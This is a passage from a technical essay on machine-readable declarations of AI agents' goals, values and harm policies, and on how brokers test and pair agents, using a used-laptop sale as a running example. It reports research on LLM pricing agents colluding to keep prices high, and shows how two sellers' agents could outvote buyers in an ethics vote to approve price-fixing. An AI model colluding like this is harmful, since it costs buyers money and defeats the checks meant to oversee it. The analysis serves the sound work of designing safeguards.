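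The example breaks two of AEGIS's rules. It omits the action proposal's mandatory timestamp and gives the expected outcome in ordinary sentences, where the draft calls for structured data. The second error matters more because AEGIS describes the authorisation decision as deterministic, but a gateway must interpret the sentences to compare them with a goal's scope, and the draft leaves how to do so to each implementer.

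### Ways of writing a goal

The owner of the laptop-buying agent might ask for "a decent used laptop for my daughter's course, not too expensive". An operator can write this goal in a declaration as a sentence, an entry from a fixed vocabulary, or a condition that software can test.

A sentence can express anything the owner can put into words, including the daughter's course, which a laptop vocabulary is unlikely to cover. But one language model may interpret "not too expensive" as 400 dollars and another as 700, and a broker cannot show that either interpretation is wrong.

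With a fixed vocabulary, two agents that choose the same entry match exactly. *ACPM* (2026), an Internet-Draft that describes what agents offer, restricts offers to closed, ordered or structured vocabularies so that software can compare or rank two profiles mechanically. However, the owner's wish has to fit an entry that somebody else wrote, so some wishes may not be covered. Operators can also mean different things by the same label. Two can declare `principal_benefit` when one means the lowest price and the other means the owner's long-term satisfaction. IDL identifies classes of intent by web-style identifiers that software treats as opaque, so a program can tell whether two identifiers are the same but not whether two different ones mean nearly the same thing.

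A formal condition such as `price <= 600 && ram_gb >= 16` is the most precise form, because any two programs with the same facts reach the same answer. It is also the easiest to satisfy in a way the owner would not want. For example, a stolen laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory at 300 dollars passes. The answer also depends on who supplies the facts. If only the seller knows how much memory the laptop has, the program has to rely on the seller's claim.

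Several designs therefore combine these forms. The DDSE Foundation's *Artifact Details* describes a Goal Card that requires a summary of the intent alongside constraints and acceptance criteria. Haryanto's *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI* divides an intent into three parts: a goal in plain language, formal constraints, and guidance for borderline cases. For a company's finance agent, the goal might be to keep the company solvent, the constraint might be `runway_months >= 6` (at least six months of cash), and the guidance might be not to rely on optimistic forecasts when cash is nearly that low. Each intent also has an expiry date and names the person who decides when an action falls outside it. The agent can't create, alter or revoke an intent.

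In this design, a program checks the formal constraints first. If the action passes, a second language model compares it with the plain-language goal and the guidance, looking for actions that satisfy the constraints but still do harm. The second check can turn an approval into a refusal or a referral, but can never reverse a refusal. In the laptop example, guidance to ask for proof of purchase when a price is suspiciously low would probably catch the stolen machine. Haryanto's position paper leaves implementation and testing to later work, which could test whether a seller's message that misleads the buyer's model also misleads the model that checks it.

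### Ranking and weights

The values in the Alignment Card's example are unranked. `principal_benefit` comes before `minimal_data`, but Mnemom does not explain in the README whether the order matters. If a seller offered a discount in exchange for the owner's purchase history, the two values would conflict, and a reader of the card couldn't predict whether the agent would accept.

Under a strict ranking of values, an agent compares its options on the most important value and looks at the next value only to break a tie. With numerical weights, it scores each option on every value, multiplies each score by that value's weight and adds the results. Agent Values Framework's *Data model* gives each value a weight between 0 and 1, such as 0.95 for integrity.

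The two methods can choose differently even when they agree about which value matters most. For example, a buyer's agent that ranks privacy above saving money might have two offers. A shop charges 560 dollars and asks for no personal details. A private seller charges 440 dollars and asks for the buyer's phone number. The agent scores privacy at 1.0 for the shop and 0.7 for the private seller. Its score for saving runs from 0 at 600 dollars to 1 at 400 dollars, so the shop gets 0.2 and the private seller gets 0.8.

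A strict ranking picks the shop, because 1.0 beats 0.7 on privacy and the price never comes into it. With a weight of 0.6 on privacy and 0.4 on saving, the totals are:

Shop: 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68

Private seller: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.74

The weighted agent buys from the private seller, although privacy has the larger weight. It would choose the shop only if the weight on privacy were above two thirds.

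The effect of the weights also depends on the scoring scale, which a declaration can easily omit. If the score for saving reached 1 at 300 dollars instead of 400, the same two weights would give the shop about 0.65 and the private seller about 0.63, and the agent would switch to the shop. A reader therefore learns very little from a published weight of 0.6 without the scoring rule. The Agent Values Framework's value model has fields for a weight, a description, a category and lists of keywords, but not for a scale.

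Publishing the scale creates a different problem, because anyone can then work out how large a saving the agent will accept in return for personal data. On the original scale, this agent gives up the phone number for any saving above 90 dollars, so a seller who knows that can ask for the number and offer a 91-dollar discount.

A strict ranking reveals no such rate, but it can be too rigid. An agent that put privacy first would pay 600 dollars for a laptop rather than give an email address to get it for 420. Feng's draft has a coarser alternative in its travel-planning example, where the parties agree on one of three named objectives: lowest cost, shortest duration or balanced. That is easy to read and hard to exploit, but the difficult question of how to weigh cost against duration now depends on how "balanced" is defined.

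For most owners, it makes sense to write the values they will not trade off at all as limits. The agent discards every offer that breaks a limit, then ranks or weighs the remaining offers.

### Kinds of harm policy

A list of forbidden actions is the simplest harm policy to write and to check, since a program only has to compare names. It is also easy to get around, often by accident.

Suppose the operator of a buying agent forbids `share_address` and permits `search`, `compare`, `message_seller` and `fill_form`. The seller replies with a link to a delivery calculator. The agent opens the page and enters the owner's street and house number to get the total price. The seller runs the page, so it now has the address. A check that compares action names finds no violation, because the log contains `fill_form`, which is permitted, and no `share_address`. The operator could also forbid `fill_form`,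 but then the agent couldn't do much shopping.

A list can also miss a harm that is split into smaller actions. If its operator allows purchases, an agent with the Alignment Card's trigger for purchases above 100 could make two purchases of 90 without activating it. A list of forbidden actions also doesn't cover failures to act, such as not telling the owner that the manufacturer has recalled the laptop's battery.

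A limit on outcomes describes the harm to avoid, such as the seller learning the owner's address before payment. This limit applies whether the address would leak through the delivery calculator, a chatty message or a screenshot of an old invoice. Haryanto's minimum of six months of cash is the same kind of limit, because it applies no matter which purchase would bring the company below it. IDL has a coarse version, a maximum impact level of none, low, medium, high or critical, though two operators may well disagree about what counts as medium.

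To follow a limit on outcomes, the agent has to predict where the address will end up before it types anything. An agent that mistakes the calculator for a courier's website will predict that the seller won't receive the address. The expected outcome in an AEGIS intent claim has the same weakness, because the agent whose judgment is in question makes the prediction. An outside checker also needs to see the result, which is harder than reading the name of an action in a log.

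An agent must stop or ask in cases the operator could not decide in advance. Under IDL's sample escalation policy, the agent pauses and notifies a supervising agent if the impact would exceed medium, asks a human for approval if its confidence is below 0.7, and halts if it reaches the edge of its permitted scope. In any other case the policy covers, it halts and reports by default. Sato (2026) identifies similar occasions in *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems*: a decision goes beyond the agent's authorisation, a policy requires human judgment, or the agent reaches the limit of what it can do reliably.

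The confidence trigger fails when the agent is wrong but confident. Sato's Intent Declaration Primitive partly addresses this by having the enforcement component log a warning when an agent's stated confidence is systematically out of line with how its actions turn out. That helps after a run of mistakes, but not with the first one. A declaration that requires the agent to ask its owner also needs to include instructions for when the owner doesn't reply. The laptop seller has only two days and the owner may be asleep, so without those instructions the agent is either stuck or free to improvise.

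In another draft, Sato points out that a human reviewer could approve something they shouldn't, such as market manipulation, and argues for prohibitions that no instruction or approval can lift. A declaration therefore needs to separate actions that require approval from actions the agent won't take even with approval.

### When two rules collide

The more rules a declaration has, the more often they contradict one another. Meyer and Inclezan (2021), in *APIA*, describe an agent that pursues goals while following two sorts of policy. An authorisation policy states which actions are permitted, and an obligation policy states which actions the agent must take or must refrain from. A careless operator might write these two rules for the laptop buyer:

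permitted(send_address)

obl(¬send_address) if ¬paid

The first rule permits the agent to send the address, but the second obliges it not to until it has paid. The two rules contradict each other before payment, and earlier work on the policy language did not settle how permissions and obligations interact. Meyer and Inclezan add two principles: an agent must have permission to do anything it is obliged to do, and must not have permission to do anything it is obliged not to do. A logic solver applying these principles rejects the pair of rules.

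The operator can repair the policy by weakening the permission to a default:

normally permitted(send_address)

obl(¬send_address) if ¬paid

The obligation now counts as an exception. Before payment the agent may not send the address, and afterwards it may.

Two defaults can also conflict. The buyer's agent might normally have to answer a seller's questions and keep its budget private. If the seller asks about the budget, the operator needs a further rule, prefer(d₂, d₁), which gives the budget rule d₂ priority over the answering rule d₁. IDL has a single rule that a denial overrides a permission, which is simpler but doesn't resolve conflicts between two duties.

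A policy may also have no rule for an action. Meyer and Inclezan call a set of actions strongly compliant if the policy permits every one, non-compliant if it prohibits any, and weakly compliant if it prohibits none but leaves at least one undecided. The person who controls the agent can accept only strongly compliant plans, or prefer them but accept a weakly compliant plan when there is no other. Under the second option, if the buyer's rules mention the address but not the phone number, the agent buys from the shop that asks for nothing and gives out the number only if no such shop exists.

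Formats differ in how they treat what a file does not mention. IDL requires software to treat any dimension or operator it does not recognise as outside the agent's envelope, which triggers escalation. Mnemom's verification tests whether each action falls within the declared bounds, so an unlisted action should fail. Without such a rule, two readers of the same file can reach opposite conclusions about anything it leaves out.

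### A declaration for the laptop buyer

The file below combines the principal and the audit entry from the Alignment Card, the category from Syntelos, the expiry date and the mix of text and formal conditions from Haryanto's design, and IDL's idea of a fallback for when nobody answers. It does not follow any published format.

```json
{
  "format_version": "1.0",
  "agent_id": "did:web:buyer.example.com",
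  "declared_by": "operator",
  "valid_until": "2026-10-31T18:00:00Z",
  "principal": { "type": "human", "relationship": "delegated_authority" },
  "goal": {
    "stated_as": "report",
    "category": "/trade/deal",
    "role": "buyer",
    "text": "Get a working used laptop at a good price.",
    "achieved_when": "owner_has_laptop && laptop_passed_test"
  },
  "limits": [
    { "rule": "total_paid_usd <= 600", "owed_to": "owner", "visible_to": "broker" },
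    { "rule": "paid || !address_disclosed", "owed_to": "owner" },
    { "rule": "!seller_contact_passed_on", "owed_to": "seller" }
  ],
  "forbidden_actions": ["share_credentials", "open_credit_account"],
  "stop_or_ask": [
    { "when": "payment_requested_off_site", "do": "stop" },
    { "when": "action_not_listed || rule_unclear", "do": "ask_owner",
      "no_reply_after": "PT12H", "then": "decline" }
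  ],
  "allowed_actions": ["search", "compare", "message_seller", "fill_form", "pay"],
  "priorities": {
    "method": "ranking",
    "order": ["lowest_total_price", "earliest_delivery"]
  },
  "precedence": ["limits", "forbidden_actions", "stop_or_ask",
                 "allowed_actions", "priorities"],
  "audit": { "retention_days": 90, "readable_by": ["owner", "broker"] }
}
```

`format_version` identifies the rules a program should use to read the file, and `agent_id` ties the file to a domain that the operator controls. `declared_by` shows that the operator, not the model, wrote the file. Nobody should rely on the contents after the time given in `valid_until`, so the operator doesn't have to withdraw a goal that the owner has dropped. The `principal` line shows that the agent acts for a person who has delegated authority to it, but doesn't name that person.

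Within `goal`, the `stated_as` field marks the goal as a report rather than a promise. `category` and `role` hold the Syntelos label, and `text` describes the goal for people and language models. `achieved_when` formally states the condition for success, which is that the owner has the laptop and it has passed a test. Unless the operator publishes what the test consists of, this condition is as vague as the sentence in `text`.

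Each entry under `limits` is a promise, and `owed_to` names the party who can complain if it is broken. The first limit caps the total at 600 dollars, and `visible_to` restricts that figure to the broker to protect the buyer's bargaining margin. In practice the operator would have to remove the line from the public copy and send the broker a full one, because anyone can read a labelled line in a public file. The second limit reads "either payment has been made, or the address has not been disclosed". It covers any disclosure of the address, including through a delivery calculator. The third is a promise to the seller that the agent will not pass on the seller's contact details.

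`forbidden_actions` lists two actions the operator can name exactly, sharing passwords and opening a credit account. Under `stop_or_ask`, the agent stops if a seller wants payment outside the marketplace, a common sign of fraud. If it meets an action that is not on its lists, or a rule it can't apply, it asks the owner. For example, it would ask her about a request for her phone number, provided it notices that no rule covers it. If she has not replied within twelve hours ("PT12H" in standard notation), the agent declines the offer.

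`allowed_actions` includes `fill_form` and `pay` because the agent can't do its job without them, and the limits already restrict how it may use them. `priorities` can start with price, since the goal condition already covers quality and the limits cover the address. The ranking is strict, so the agent prefers a laptop that costs one dollar less even if it arrives a week later. An operator who doesn't want this could have the agent round prices to the nearest 20 dollars before comparing them.

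`precedence` settles conflicts between the parts of the file. `pay` is an allowed action, but a payment of 650 dollars breaks a limit, and limits come first. Because limits and forbidden actions also come before `stop_or_ask`, the owner's approval in a chat message doesn't lift them. She would need the operator to publish a new declaration, which gives her time to reconsider if a seller is pressing her. The `audit` line is a commitment to keep records for 90 days, and it lists the owner and the broker as the only parties who may read them. A seller who suspects that the agent has passed on the seller's contact details would have to ask the broker to check.

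## When the goals of two agents are compatible

After reading both laptop declarations, a broker has to decide whether to introduce the two agents. It could require only that their goals do not contradict each other, or it could require a deal that benefits both owners and follows both sets of rules. The table lists four tests, from weakest to strictest.

| Test | Condition | What the broker needs to know |
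|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Some possible state of the world satisfies both goals | The goals |
| Feasibility | The agents can reach such a state with the money, goods, tools and time available | Their resources and capabilities |
| Mutual gain | Some joint plan for reaching it leaves each agent better off than acting alone | What each outcome is worth to each owner |
| Permissibility | A plan that passes the mutual-gain test also breaks neither harm policy | The harm policies |

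### The laptop pair

The laptop pair passes the consistency test. If the buyer's owner has the laptop and the seller's owner has 500 dollars, both agents have achieved their goals. The pair would fail if the seller wanted at least 650 dollars, because no payment can be both at most 600 and at least 650.

The pair is also feasible, because the seller has a laptop, the buyer's payment token covers 600 dollars, and two days are enough to complete a sale. The suspended seller from the earlier example would pass the consistency test but fail the feasibility test.

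For the mutual-gain test, suppose that each price limit is what the laptop is really worth to that owner. At a price *p*, the buyer gains 600 − *p* and the seller gains *p* − 450. Together they gain:

(600 − *p*) + (*p* − 450) = 150

The price cancels out, so it affects only how the two owners divide the 150 dollars. At 520 dollars the buyer gains 80 and the seller 70. At 599 the pair still passes, although the buyer gains only a dollar. Delivery costs and good alternatives both reduce the 150 dollars. If a shop sells an identical laptop for 560 dollars, the buyer gains only from prices below 560, which leaves 110 dollars to divide.

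The obvious plan, home delivery, is not permissible because of the conflict over the address. Both owners would gain from it at a total of 540 dollars, including a 20-dollar delivery charge, but the buyer's agent would have to break its harm policy to get the quote.

A pickup point solves this. The buyer's agent gives the seller the public address of a shop that holds parcels, and the seller quotes 10 dollars to send the laptop there. The buyer pays, and the owner collects the parcel with a code. The seller has an address before it quotes, the home address stays private, and the two sides still have 140 dollars to divide.

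A broker needs to find only one acceptable plan to show that two agents are compatible, but it must rule out every plan to show that they are not. A broker that considered only home delivery would have rejected this pair. It is therefore more useful for a broker to report which rule blocked the plans it tried than to return only "incompatible", because an owner who sees the address rule may well think of a pickup point.

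### Similarity is a poor guide

In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Immanuel Kant repeats a pledge attributed to King Francis I of France, who said he wanted whatever his brother Charles, the Holy Roman Emperor, wanted. Both men wanted Milan, so their goals conflicted even though they were the same.

Two agents with identical declarations can have incompatible goals. Suppose Ana and Ben each send an agent to buy the same used laptop, and each agent declares the goal "my owner has the laptop". Once the broker replaces "my owner" with a name, the goals become "Ana has the laptop" and "Ben has the laptop", which contradict each other unless Ana and Ben are willing to share.

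If Ana and Ben each want any laptop of that model, their goals are consistent, but the pair passes the feasibility test only if the seller has at least two in stock. Their declarations are the same whatever the stock, so a broker cannot determine feasibility by comparing the text.

The buyer and the seller, by contrast, have opposite roles and disagree about the price, but each has something the other wants. Similar goals do help when one agent's success is also the other's. For example, two agents that monitor the same river for floods can share readings without either losing anything.

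Identical harm policies can also clash. Many operators would like a rule that the other side must go first. If two agents are trading a laptop, and the buyer's agent won't pay before delivery while the seller's agent won't ship before payment, the sale stalls until someone suggests that a third party hold the money.

A broker can compare declarations using text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two such lists, which is 1 when they point the same way. This works well for recognising that "second-hand notebook" and "used laptop" refer to the same thing, but it is an unreliable test of compatibility. It would give Ana and Ben the highest possible score, and it could miss details that decide whether a deal is possible. Raising the seller's minimum price from 450 to 650 dollars changes one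 digit and probably changes the embedding very little, but it rules out every price the buyer could accept. Embedding models also often place a sentence close to its negation, so "will share the address before payment" may look much like "will not share the address before payment".

### Cooperation, compromise and conflict

In *Rules of Encounter* (1994), Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin classify encounters by what each agent gains or loses from the other's presence. The classification depends on three amounts for each agent: the highest cost it would accept to achieve its goal, the cost of achieving that goal if the other agent were absent, and its share of the cost under a joint plan.

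Ana's and Ben's agents can be in any of the three situations, depending on what the seller offers. Each would pay up to 600 dollars, and they split any total equally.

| Seller's offer | Cost to each buyer without the other | Cost to each under a joint plan | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two laptops at 450 dollars each, or 840 for the pair | 450 | 420 | Cooperative |
| Two identical laptops, one at 450 dollars and one at 500 | 450 | 475 | Compromise |
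| One laptop at 450 dollars | 450 | No plan gives both a laptop | Conflict |

In a cooperative situation, each agent is better off because the other exists. The laptop buyer and seller are in this situation, since neither could make the sale alone. In a compromise between two buyers, each would rather have the seller to itself, but a laptop for 475 dollars is still better than no laptop. In a conflict, no joint plan achieves both goals at a cost both agents would accept.

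The compromise case shows that the mutual-gain test is ambiguous. "Acting alone" could mean that the other agent doesn't exist, or that it exists and the two have no deal. By the first standard, 475 dollars is a loss to both buyers. A broker should use the second, because it can't remove the other buyer. Rosenschein and Zlotkin assume that neither agent achieves its goal if negotiations fail, which makes the deal look good. In a real shop, whoever arrived second would pay 500 dollars, so the deal would only spare each buyer the risk of being second.

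In Rosenschein and Zlotkin's scheme, agents in a conflict can still cooperate as far as both goals allow and then toss a coin, with agreed odds, to decide whose goal to pursue. If Ana's and Ben's agents bid against each other for the single laptop, the price could reach 600 dollars and leave the winner with no gain. If they toss a fair coin and only the winner bids, the winner pays 450 dollars, and each agent gains 75 dollars on average. The seller loses as much as 150 dollars, and many countries prohibit this arrangement as bid rigging.

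### Measuring misalignment

These classifications sort pairs of agents, but a marketplace operator may want to know how much conflict there is in a whole population. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) adapts a model of public controversy to measure this. The adapted model divides the agents' concerns into "problem areas" and allows each agent at most one goal per area. The conflict value *c* is the probability that two goals are incompatible, from 0 for fully compatible goals to 1 for mutually exclusive ones.

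Misalignment in one area is the probability that two different agents, drawn at random, have incompatible goals. In other words, it is the average of *c* over all pairs. If all the different goals in the area are mutually exclusive, it comes to:

misalignment = Σ 2 × |A_g| × |A_g′| / (|A| × (|A| − 1))

Here |A| is the number of agents and |A_g| is the number that hold goal *g*. The sum covers each pair of different goals once. Suppose a marketplace has ten agents. Six want to disclose an address only after payment, three demand one before payment, and one has no goal in this area. An agent with no goal conflicts with nobody, so the misalignment is:

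2 × 6 × 3 / (10 × 9) = 0.4

Two agents drawn at random have a 40 percent chance of clashing over addresses.

To combine several areas, Kierans and colleagues give each agent a weight between 0 and 1 for how much it cares about each area. In each area, they multiply a pair's conflict value by the geometric mean of the two agents' weights, √(w₁ × w₂), and then they average the products across the areas. If either agent doesn't care about an area at all, the product for that area is zero.

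For the original laptop pair, take three areas: price, address and deadline. The price limits overlap, so their conflict value is 0. The buyer has no goal about the deadline, so that value is also 0. The address rules clash with a value of 1, and we can suppose that the buyer gives the address a weight of 0.9 and the seller 0.4. The overall score is:

(0 + 1 × √(0.9 × 0.4) + 0) / 3 = 0.6 / 3 = 0.2

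The address clash blocks home delivery entirely, even though the score is only 0.2. Adding six more areas in which the agents have no conflict would lower the score to about 0.07 without making the sale any more likely. In the paper's simulations, too, populations with the same average conflict have similar scores whether the conflict is concentrated in one area or spread over several. Averaging makes sense for describing a population, but a broker deciding on one pair should look at each area separately, because a total conflict in one area can be enough to stop a deal.

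The score also depends on how the analyst describes the goals. The price conflict is 0 between "pay at most 600" and "receive at least 450", but it could be 1 between "pay as little as possible" and "receive as much as possible". Identical goals have a conflict of 0 by definition, so Ana and Ben are perfectly aligned if the analyst records both their goals as "get the laptop", but in total conflict if the analyst records who is to get it.

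The simulations put randomly generated agents into abstract worlds. With three mutually exclusive goals, misalignment settles at about 0.67 as the population grows, and it peaks when agents are spread evenly over the goals. Kierans and colleagues give (*k* − 1)/*k* as the maximum for *k* such goals. Large, evenly divided populations approach that value, but smaller ones can exceed it. For example, two agents with opposite goals score 1 rather than 0.5. The simulations confirm how the misalignment formula behaves, but they can't show whether real agents with high scores work together badly, because the conflict values are inputs that somebody has to estimate first.

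### The value coherence handshake

The Agent Alignment Protocol includes a check that agents can run on each other before they start work, which Mnemom calls the value coherence handshake. An agent passes its own Alignment Card, the other agent's card and a description of the task to the `check_coherence` function. The function returns a verdict on whether the two agents are compatible, a score and details of how their values align. If the verdict is negative, the agents can refer the matter to their principals or negotiate a narrower task, as suggested in the sample code.

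Neither the README nor the description published with release 0.4.0 explains how the function calculates the score, what score a pair needs, or whether a value that appears on only one card counts against them. The 0.50 threshold in the README applies to a different check, which compares an agent's recorded actions with its own card.

The treatment of missing values could change the result completely. The buyer's card from the earlier example declares `principal_benefit`, `transparency` and `minimal_data`. Suppose the seller's card declares `principal_benefit` and `fast_sale`. A rule based on overlap might give a score of 0.25, because the cards share one of four different values. A rule that treated missing values as neutral and counted only declared conflicts would report no conflict, because the seller hasn't declared anything on the buyer's `conflicts_with` list.

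Neither rule would be a good test for these two agents. They share the value `principal_benefit`, but it means a low price for one principal and a high price for the other, so they disagree over it. Neither rule would detect the address clash unless the cards contained matching identifiers for it. Counting only declared conflicts would also miss some of the buyer's objections. The buyer objects to `hidden_fees`, but a seller that charges them probably wouldn't list them as a value. An empty card would pass with every agent because it declares nothing that could conflict.

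Even a perfect comparison of values would cover only part of the permissibility test. The cards don't contain goals, stock levels or price limits, so the handshake can't test for feasibility or mutual gain unless the task description includes that information. The command-line version takes only the two cards. Ana's and Ben's agents, with identical cards, would presumably pass with the best possible score and then compete for the same laptop. Mnemom warns that the handshake compares declared values and does not verify that agents hold them or will act on them.

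### Compatible agents can harm outsiders

Suppose two sellers' agents each have a laptop to sell and would accept 450 dollars for it. If they compete for buyers, they might end up selling at 460. A broker introduces them, and they agree that neither will sell for less than 580. The pair passes all four tests: their goals are consistent, the plan is feasible, each seller gains 120 dollars, and neither has a harm policy that covers prices.

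Two buyers who pay 580 dollars each lose the 120 that the sellers gain. A third buyer, with a limit of 520, buys nothing, although either seller would have accepted that price without the agreement. The tests detect none of this harm because they cover only the two agents being matched.

Sellers already use much simpler software to fix prices. In 2015 David Topkins pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing the prices of posters on Amazon's marketplace, where he and other sellers had used pricing algorithms to carry out their agreement. An explicit agreement may not be necessary. Emilio Calvano and colleagues found in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that pricing algorithms in a simulated market learned to keep prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found similar behaviour in pricing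 agents built on language models in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024).

Machine-readable declarations could make such coordination easier. In 1992 the US Justice Department sued eight airlines and the company that distributed their fares by computer. It alleged that the airlines used the start and end dates attached to fares to propose increases to one another and negotiate over them. The airlines settled and accepted limits on the practice. A seller could send competing agents a similar message by publicly declaring that it will not go below 580 dollars.

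A fifth test requiring that no outsider be worse off would be far too strict. When Ana buys the last laptop, Ben is worse off, but that is no reason to prevent the sale. The test has to distinguish harm caused by ordinary competition from harm caused by suppressing it, which requires a rule about conduct as well as a comparison of outcomes. An operator could add a limit such as "make no agreement with another seller on price" and list buyers as the party to whom it is owed. The price agreement would then fail the permissibility test. But sellers who want to fix prices won't add this limit, so the marketplace or the broker would have to impose it.

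The measure developed by Kierans and colleagues can at least reveal a conflict with outsiders, because its result depends on which agents the analyst counts. The two sellers alone have a misalignment of 0 on price. If the analyst adds eight buyers who all want competitive prices, the score for the ten agents is 2 × 2 × 8 / 90, or about 0.36. This score indicates that there is a conflict but not who is in the wrong.

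### Letting agents vote on ethics

Another response is to let a wider group of agents judge an action before it goes ahead. Ranjan, Gupta and Singh (2025), in *LOKA Protocol*, propose this as part of a larger design for agent identity, security and governance. Each agent has an ethics profile that lists its field, its jurisdiction and a set of weighted principles. The sample profile, for a healthcare agent in the EU, gives privacy a weight of 0.9 and utility 0.6.

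The agents vote to approve or deny the proposed action. Each vote is weighted by the agent's reputation multiplied by an urgency factor, and a decision needs more than half of the total weight. If neither side reaches that level, the matter can be settled by a human, a rule of the relevant jurisdiction or a rotating committee of trusted agents.

In a hypothetical vote on the sellers' agreement, the two sellers each have a reputation of 0.9 and an urgency factor of 1, for a combined weight of 1.8. Three buyers each have a reputation of 0.5 and an urgency factor of 0.8, for a combined weight of 1.2. The sellers have 60 percent of the weight, so they can approve their own price-fixing. Because they have a majority, the vote alone would not trigger the fallback to a human or to the law. The design also includes audits and human oversight of critical decisions, which might catch the agreement.

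The outcome therefore depends on who gets a vote and how much each vote counts. The proposal's sample code takes the list of voters as given and stores an urgency factor for each agent. This factor affects the result only when it differs between agents, but letting it differ gives each agent a reason to exaggerate how urgent its business is.

The sample code does not yet connect an agent's principles to the action under vote. It approves any action if the first principle in the agent's profile has a weight above 0.5. Applied to the healthcare profile, it would approve sharing patient data because privacy has a weight of 0.9, even though the profile records a vote to deny for that same reason. The code is only an illustration, with a comment marking where the real logic would go, but that logic is the difficult part of the proposal. The promise to keep each agent's ethical preferences private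 during a vote is also in tension with an audit log that records every agent's vote and justification.

Ranjan, Gupta and Singh call LOKA a conceptual framework and report no experiments. They leave prototypes and simulations to future work and acknowledge that large-scale deployment would need rigorous testing. A marketplace can handle price-fixing more simply. Most countries already outlaw price-fixing, so the marketplace can reject any agreement between sellers on price, regardless of how the other agents would vote.

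## How a broker finds and pairs agents

A broker must know enough about two agents to test whether they are compatible, but agents have reasons to keep some of that information private. *Middle-Agents for the Internet* (Decker, Sycara and Williamson, 1997) sorts intermediaries into nine categories, based on who initially knows what the requester wants and who initially knows what the provider can do.

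| Who knows what the requester wants | Only the provider knows what it can do | The intermediary knows too | The intermediary and the requester know too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the requester | Broadcaster | Front agent | Matchmaker or yellow pages |
| The requester and the intermediary | Anonymizer | Broker | Recommender |
| The requester, the intermediary and the provider | Blackboard | Introducer or bodyguard | Arbitrator |

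In the laptop market, the buyer is the requester and the seller is the provider. A blackboard shows every seller the buyer's wishes, and each seller decides whether to reply. A matchmaker publishes what the sellers offer, so the buyer can send a short query and keep its detailed preferences private while choosing. A broker in the narrow sense has both sides' information, and each side learns only what the broker passes on.

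*Larks* (Sycara, Widoff and colleagues, 2002) points out that a matchmaker, unlike a relaying broker, does not become a data bottleneck, though the agents may have to exchange more messages themselves.

| | Matchmaker | Relaying broker |
|---|---|---|
| What it learns | Adverts and queries | Also the offers, the final price and the delivery details |
| What it controls | Which sellers are on the list, and in what order | Which seller gets the request, and what each side hears from the other |
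| If it goes offline | New agents get no introductions, but existing pairs carry on | Deals in progress stop |

Decker and colleagues found that brokered systems are more vulnerable to certain failures than systems with matchmakers, but adapt faster when agents come and go and can meet some privacy needs that matchmakers cannot. For example, a relaying broker that detects that a seller has left can send the next request elsewhere, while a buyer with yesterday's list has to discover the seller's absence itself.

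### Five filters

Careful comparison is slow, and a matchmaker may have thousands of adverts to compare with each request. LARKS, the language that Sycara and colleagues designed, deals with this by running cheap tests before expensive ones. An agent fills in a form with its field of work, its inputs and outputs, the conditions on each, and optional definitions of the words it uses. The same form can be an advert or a request. The matchmaker then applies up to five filters:

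1. Context matching compares a few keywords and discards adverts from unrelated fields.
2. Profile comparison treats each form as a document and compares the words in it, giving rare words more weight.
3. Similarity matching compares inputs with inputs and outputs with outputs. It also uses the meanings of words, so "computer" is closer to "notebook" than to "book".
4. Signature matching checks types of data. A service that accepts lists of numbers or text can take a list of whole numbers.
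5. Constraint matching checks whether the conditions in the advert logically fit those in the request.

The weight of a word in the profile filter is the number of times it occurs in the form, multiplied by log(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of forms and *n* is the number that contain the word. If 900 of 1,000 adverts mention "laptop", each mention has a weight of about 0.1, using natural logarithms. If only ten mention "refurbished", each mention has a weight of about 4.6. A shared "refurbished" is therefore much stronger evidence that two forms match than a shared "laptop".

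Constraint matching requires two implications:

request's input conditions ⇒ advert's input conditions

advert's output conditions ⇒ request's output conditions

The provider must accept everything the requester might send and deliver at least what the requester needs. Sycara and colleagues give the example of an agent that wants to sort a list of at most 100 whole numbers and a provider that sorts lists of real numbers or text. The similarity filter gives the pair a score of only 0.64, but the provider passes the last filter. The provider has no length limit, so it accepts any list the requester could send, and it returns the list sorted. Sycara and colleagues call this a plug-in match because the provider can fill the place the request describes. The reverse fails because an agent that needs to sort text cannot use a service for whole numbers.

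No program can decide every implication of this kind, so LARKS uses a narrower test that accepts only true implications but misses some of them. For faster results, a user can also switch off the later filters and use only a closeness score, but the matches are less precise. For example, an agent that requests the location of a dealer selling a certain computer may be matched with a provider that can supply the dealer's price and phone number but not the address.

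### Four grades of match

In *Semantic Matching of Web Services Capabilities*, Paolucci, Kawamura and colleagues (2002) give each match a grade instead of a score. They wanted to improve UDDI, a registry of web services that supported keyword search but could not express a request such as "a service that sells cars". Adverts and requests use concepts from a shared hierarchy, and the grade depends on where the advertised and requested concepts are in that hierarchy.

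Take a hierarchy in which electronics includes computers and phones, computers include laptops, and laptops include gaming laptops. A buyer's agent requests a laptop:

| Advertised output | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Exact | The concepts are the same |
| Computer | Exact | Laptops are directly below computers |
| Electronics | Plug-in | Laptops are further down, under electronics |
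| Gaming laptop | Subsumes | The advert covers only part of what the request covers |
| Phone | Fail | Neither concept includes the other |

"Computer" gets the top grade because Paolucci and colleagues assume that a provider advertising a category commits to supplying every type directly below it. They trust broader adverts less, so "electronics" gets a lower grade. But a shop that advertises electronics still ranks above the gaming specialist, even though the shop may have no laptops and the specialist certainly has one. A buyer who would be happy with any laptop should therefore prefer the specialist.

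When a request has several outputs, the match gets the worst of their grades. The system compares inputs in the opposite direction, because the requester has to supply what the provider needs. This would catch part of the dispute over the address, because the match fails if the seller's advert lists a delivery address as an input and the buyer's request doesn't supply one. But a buyer that will give its address after payment could truthfully list it and still match, because the lists don't record when each input becomes available.

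The grades rank matches but don't show how much better one match is than another. To average the grades over several inputs and outputs, a broker has to turn them into numbers. In *LOG4SWS.KOM*, Schulte, Lampe and colleagues object that earlier systems did this without specifying how to calibrate the numbers.

### Routing by intent

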